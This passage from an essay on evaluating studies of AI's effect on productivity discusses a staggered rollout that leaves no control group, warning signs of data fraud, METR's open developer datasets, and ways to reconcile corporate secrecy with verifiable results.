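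The most revealing item might have been the number of people in each arm with data at the time of the outcome. The groups got the tool about six months apart, and every team had it by about the middle of 2023. The headline gains come from the last five months of data, which end in June 2024, so the number of untreated people would have been zero. Any comparison in those months had to be between longer and shorter use, or between teams and their own past. This should have stopped readers from treating the 44% as the result of a simple randomised comparison, though it isn't evidence of fraud, since honest researchers make the same mistake.

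Inspecting the raw data might also have exposed the problem. Hopewell and colleagues note that fraud in some medical trials becomes evident only when someone inspects the raw data. Specialist readers can sometimes spot signs of fraud without the data. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists several warning signs, including implausibly tidy results and a measure of novelty that makes little sense across such different materials. The post appeared on the day of MIT's statement, so its author had the benefit of hindsight.

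These items would not stop a determined forger, who could invent checklist entries as easily as data. They help most when they point to a third party who can confirm them, such as a registry, an ethics board or a named manager.

### What open data allow

METR published the full datasets from both of its experiments with software developers. TFD could reanalyse the second experiment only because its data were public. Readers who dislike METR's adjustment for task difficulty can calculate the slowdown without it. By contrast, outsiders could only argue about whether the materials paper's account was plausible.

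Open data can't show what the developers who refused to join METR's second experiment would have done. METR could also publish its data more easily than most companies could, because its participants worked on open-source projects. An employer that published every worker's output would expose its staff, and chat logs can identify a person even with the names removed.

Many authors offer data "on reasonable request", which is a weak promise. Hopewell and colleagues report that during the covid-19 pandemic many trial teams said they intended to share their data but didn't. Authors who can't share their data should explain why and say which parts they are holding back. A company that can't release chat logs may still be able to release each participant's arm, score and time.

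### Reasons for secrecy and partial remedies

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a trial can reveal unreleased products, confidential work or private information about employees, and if the trial involves dangerous tasks, it can also create a security risk. These reasons can justify withholding particular details, but seldom the overall effect and its confidence interval.

A contract can protect publication if both sides sign it before anyone sees the results. Paskov and colleagues report this recommendation from one of the practitioners they interviewed, but point out that it depends on bargaining power. Researchers who need a company's model or its workers may be unable to refuse the company a veto over publication. A reasonable compromise would give the company a month to remove agreed kinds of confidential detail, but no right to block the main result. The paper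 should describe these terms.

Independent analysts are another safeguard, provided they get the original records. If company staff first remove sessions they consider unusable, the results may be biased even if an outside statistician analyzes the remaining data correctly. Ideally, the analyst would receive the random assignments and usage logs directly from the systems that produced them.

When data can't be made public, outsiders can run their own analyses inside a secure system and take away only summary tables. Paskov and colleagues suggest similar controlled access to fixed versions of AI models, which would let another team repeat a trial with the same model. A company that alone decides who gets access can keep out its critics, so a university or public archive would be a better gatekeeper.
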